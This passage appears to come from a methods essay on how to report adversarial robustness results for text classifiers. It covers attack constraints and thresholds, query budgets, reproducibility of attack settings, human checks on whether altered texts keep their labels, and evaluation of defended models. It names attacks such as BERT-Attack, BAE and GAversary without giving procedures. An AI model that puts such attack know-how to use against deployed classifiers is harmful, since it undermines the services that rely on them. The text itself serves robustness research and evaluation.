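A robustness figure should come with the full list of constraints, including the similarity model and every threshold, because the name of an attack doesn't identify them. For example, *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* describes BERT-Attack as masking each word before predicting replacements, but the original attack leaves the word visible. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends choosing thresholds from human ratings. As the two imaginary teams show, those ratings should cover labels as well as meaning.

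The query budget matters for a similar reason. GAversary used seven times as many queries as A2T on MR, so some of its advantage may come from trying more versions. Accuracy at several fixed limits, such as 50, 200 and 1,000 queries per text, is more useful than an average number of queries, because the owner of a service that blocks users after 200 attempts could look up the relevant figure. Papers should also report settings clearly enough for others to repeat the attack. The GAversary paper gives a population of 60 variants in its text but 20 in its table of settings.

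Human labels make it possible to estimate a model's real errors from an attack's success rate. BAE succeeded on 54.2% of texts in Bangla. In the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people confirmed the original label for 55.4% of the English reviews that BAE had altered. If the same share applied in Bangla, the model would have made real errors on about 30% of texts. The share may differ in Bangla, and only Bangla speakers could measure it. A sample of 100 or 200 successful attacks is enough for a rough estimate.

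A report should also state whether the attacker searched for new texts against the model under test or reused texts made for another model. For a defended model, it should state what the attacker knew about the defence and whether the search ran against the whole system. It should present the defended and undefended models' results under the same attack together, along with both models' accuracy on unaltered texts.
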